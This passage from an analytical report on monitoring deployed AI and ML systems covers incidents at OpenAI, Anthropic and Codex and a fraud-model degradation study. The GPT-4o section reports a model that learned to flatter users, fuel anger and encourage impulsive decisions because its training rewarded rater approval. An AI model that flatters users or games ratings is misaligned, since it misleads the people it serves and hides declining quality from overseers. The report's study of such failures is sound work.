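Some operators have published accounts of declines that their monitoring missed. These accounts show that proxies can fail, but even a large number of them would not show how often, because companies tend to publish one only after many users have complained. Suppose monitors catch 900 of 1,000 declines in quality across the industry, and companies publish accounts of five of the 100 that were missed. Outsiders would read about five failures, but they could read about the same five if monitors had caught only 100 of the declines.

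Naveed and colleagues propose that operators sample both flagged and unflagged cases and later compare them with delayed labels, expert reviews or incident records. An operator that did this all year, including in quiet weeks, could calculate its monitor's failure rate.

In most of the incidents below, the operator had changed the model or the software around it. These incidents therefore show whether a proxy responds to a fall in quality, but provide little evidence of whether its rule still holds when the inputs change.

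### Good ratings for a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had used two main proxies for quality before the launch, offline tests and an A/B test with a small number of users. The offline tests generally looked good. The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and the users seemed to like the new model.

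Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users. It completed the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

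The ratings were a poor check partly because the update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards. A model that learns to please raters will tend to do well in a test that counts ratings, whether or not its answers have improved. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the added feedback data and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. As in the surrogate paradox, the ratings looked good while the quality they stood for got worse.

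Relying on short-term feedback was also a problem, because a user may like a flattering answer today but be worse off after a month of them. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and giving more weight to testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even if A/B tests look good. Testers' impressions are also a proxy, and OpenAI does not report how often testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so this case cannot show how many false alarms the new policy would cause.

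### Faults in a small share of requests

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude began to report worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the worse answers to three faults in the systems that run the model.

| Fault | Began | Fix or rollback | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | From 4 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and up to 16% in the worst hour |
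| Wrong server configuration | 25 August | 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | 4–12 September | The system sometimes discarded the most probable next word |

Anthropic normally used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

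A fault in a small share of requests barely changes the average. Suppose a fault lowers the success rate from 90% to 70% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting this with 80% power would take about 276,000 graded requests. If it affects 16%, the overall rate falls by 3.2 percentage points, and about 700 graded requests would be enough.

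The average also did not show how many people the fault affected. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Later messages in the same conversation were likely to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests. Comparing results by server type would have been a more sensitive test than tracking one overall score.

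User reports revealed the faults slowly. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only in late August. Complaints jumped on 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic began sending more requests to the wrong servers, but engineers did not immediately connect the two. Privacy rules also limited which conversations they could read.

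Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A similar incident followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made the coding agent worse.

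| Change | In effect | What users experienced | Internal checks before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March – 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March – 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour | Passed code reviews, automated tests and staff use |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16–20 April | Worse coding | No decline in several weeks of testing |

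In the first case, the evaluations detected a decline, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. A more accurate proxy would not have helped, because the mistake was in how much decline Anthropic considered acceptable.

In the second case, the software should have deleted old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session. Two unrelated experiments, one running only inside the company, made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic's earlier checks had the same weakness as an audit of unrepresentative cases, because staff use could not reveal a fault that seldom appeared in the version staff used. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use exactly the same version as customers.

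Engineers found the third decline only when they removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested. Anthropic does not report how many evaluations it ran or the margin of error, so the true size of the decline is uncertain. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes these instructions, and it plans to use a more gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence.

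### A partial success with Codex

Documented successes are rarer. Zito and colleagues' composite proxy performed well, but their experiments compared two versions of a product at the same time. An investigation of OpenAI's coding agent Codex comes closer to monitoring a deployed system over time.

Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes how public complaints increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, although the team saw no immediate sign of a problem in its main product metrics or its own use. The engineers then looked for differences that the overall numbers might hide:

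1. They improved the feedback command so that they could trace a complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer.
2. They ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware.
3. They trained models to predict hourly user retention from the hardware, software version, time of day and other features.

The evaluations showed slightly worse performance on some older hardware, and the retention analysis partly supported this. OpenAI removed that hardware in response to these two imperfect proxies, but Tibo gives no figures for either and does not report whether quality improved afterwards.

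When a conversation becomes too long, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. The team also found that a growing share of sessions used this feature, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each additional summary. This change in usage can lower average quality even if the model stays the same, just as more handwritten claims lower the insurer's accuracy.

User complaints can also mislead. The Codex investigation found several small faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. More people were using Codex, and more often, so complaints could have risen even if quality had stayed the same. An operator should at least divide complaints by the number of sessions before comparing weeks.

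### Predicting the decline of fraud models

None of these companies published a reference quantity showing how far quality had fallen. In card fraud, delayed labels eventually provide one. *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used such labels to test PRODEM, an error predictor developed at Mastercard. The test replayed past data and was not a live deployment.

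The study used two nine-month datasets, one with over 3 million card transactions a month and the other with about 5 million accounts. It trained a fraud model on the first two months and an error predictor on the third, then monitored the fraud model over the remaining six. The predictor is a larger neural network that learns to imitate the fraud model's scores and to recognise its mistakes. About two thirds of the cases it flagged were errors, and it found about 65% of all errors.

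PRODEM adds up the marked cases to estimate how many legitimate payments or accounts the model wrongly flags. It raises an alarm if this number exceeds its baseline by more than 25%, or if the share of fraud caught, measured by value, falls by more than 25%. The table compares the estimated and actual changes between the first and last months of monitoring.

| Dataset | Measure | Actual change | Estimated change |
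|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions | Share of fraud value caught | −55.6% | −34.1% |
| Transactions | False positives | +201% | +170% |
| Accounts | Share of fraud value caught | −32.4% | −51.3% |
| Accounts | False positives | +173% | +144% |

All four estimates moved in the right direction by more than 25%, so they would have been good enough for an alarm. They were less reliable as measurements, because PRODEM underestimated the loss of fraud detection on one dataset and overestimated it on the other, so no single correction would fix both.

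Sethi and colleagues compared PRODEM with four other label-free methods on two datasets where the fraud model's performance got much worse, and ranked the methods by how early each raised an alarm. PRODEM raised its alarm in the fourth month of monitoring on both datasets. The others, which tracked data drift or the model's confidence, did so in the fifth or sixth. But neither dataset included a stable period for comparison, so the test doesn't measure how often PRODEM would raise false alarms.

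The replay was also easier than real monitoring. The formula for the share of fraud caught divides by the total value of actual fraud, which an operator does not know until the labels arrive, though the estimate of false positives does not have this problem. Sethi and colleagues state that labels take one to six months, but their timetable leaves no gap between training the error predictor and using it. If labels took six months, the predictor's training labels would have been complete only at the end of the test, two months after its alarm. If they took one month, the operator could have measured the fourth month's decline directly in the fifth.

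Solozobov adds that monthly estimates are too coarse for decisions banks make daily or weekly, and that PRODEM gives no range of uncertainty around them. Other researchers cannot check the results on the same data, because both datasets are proprietary.
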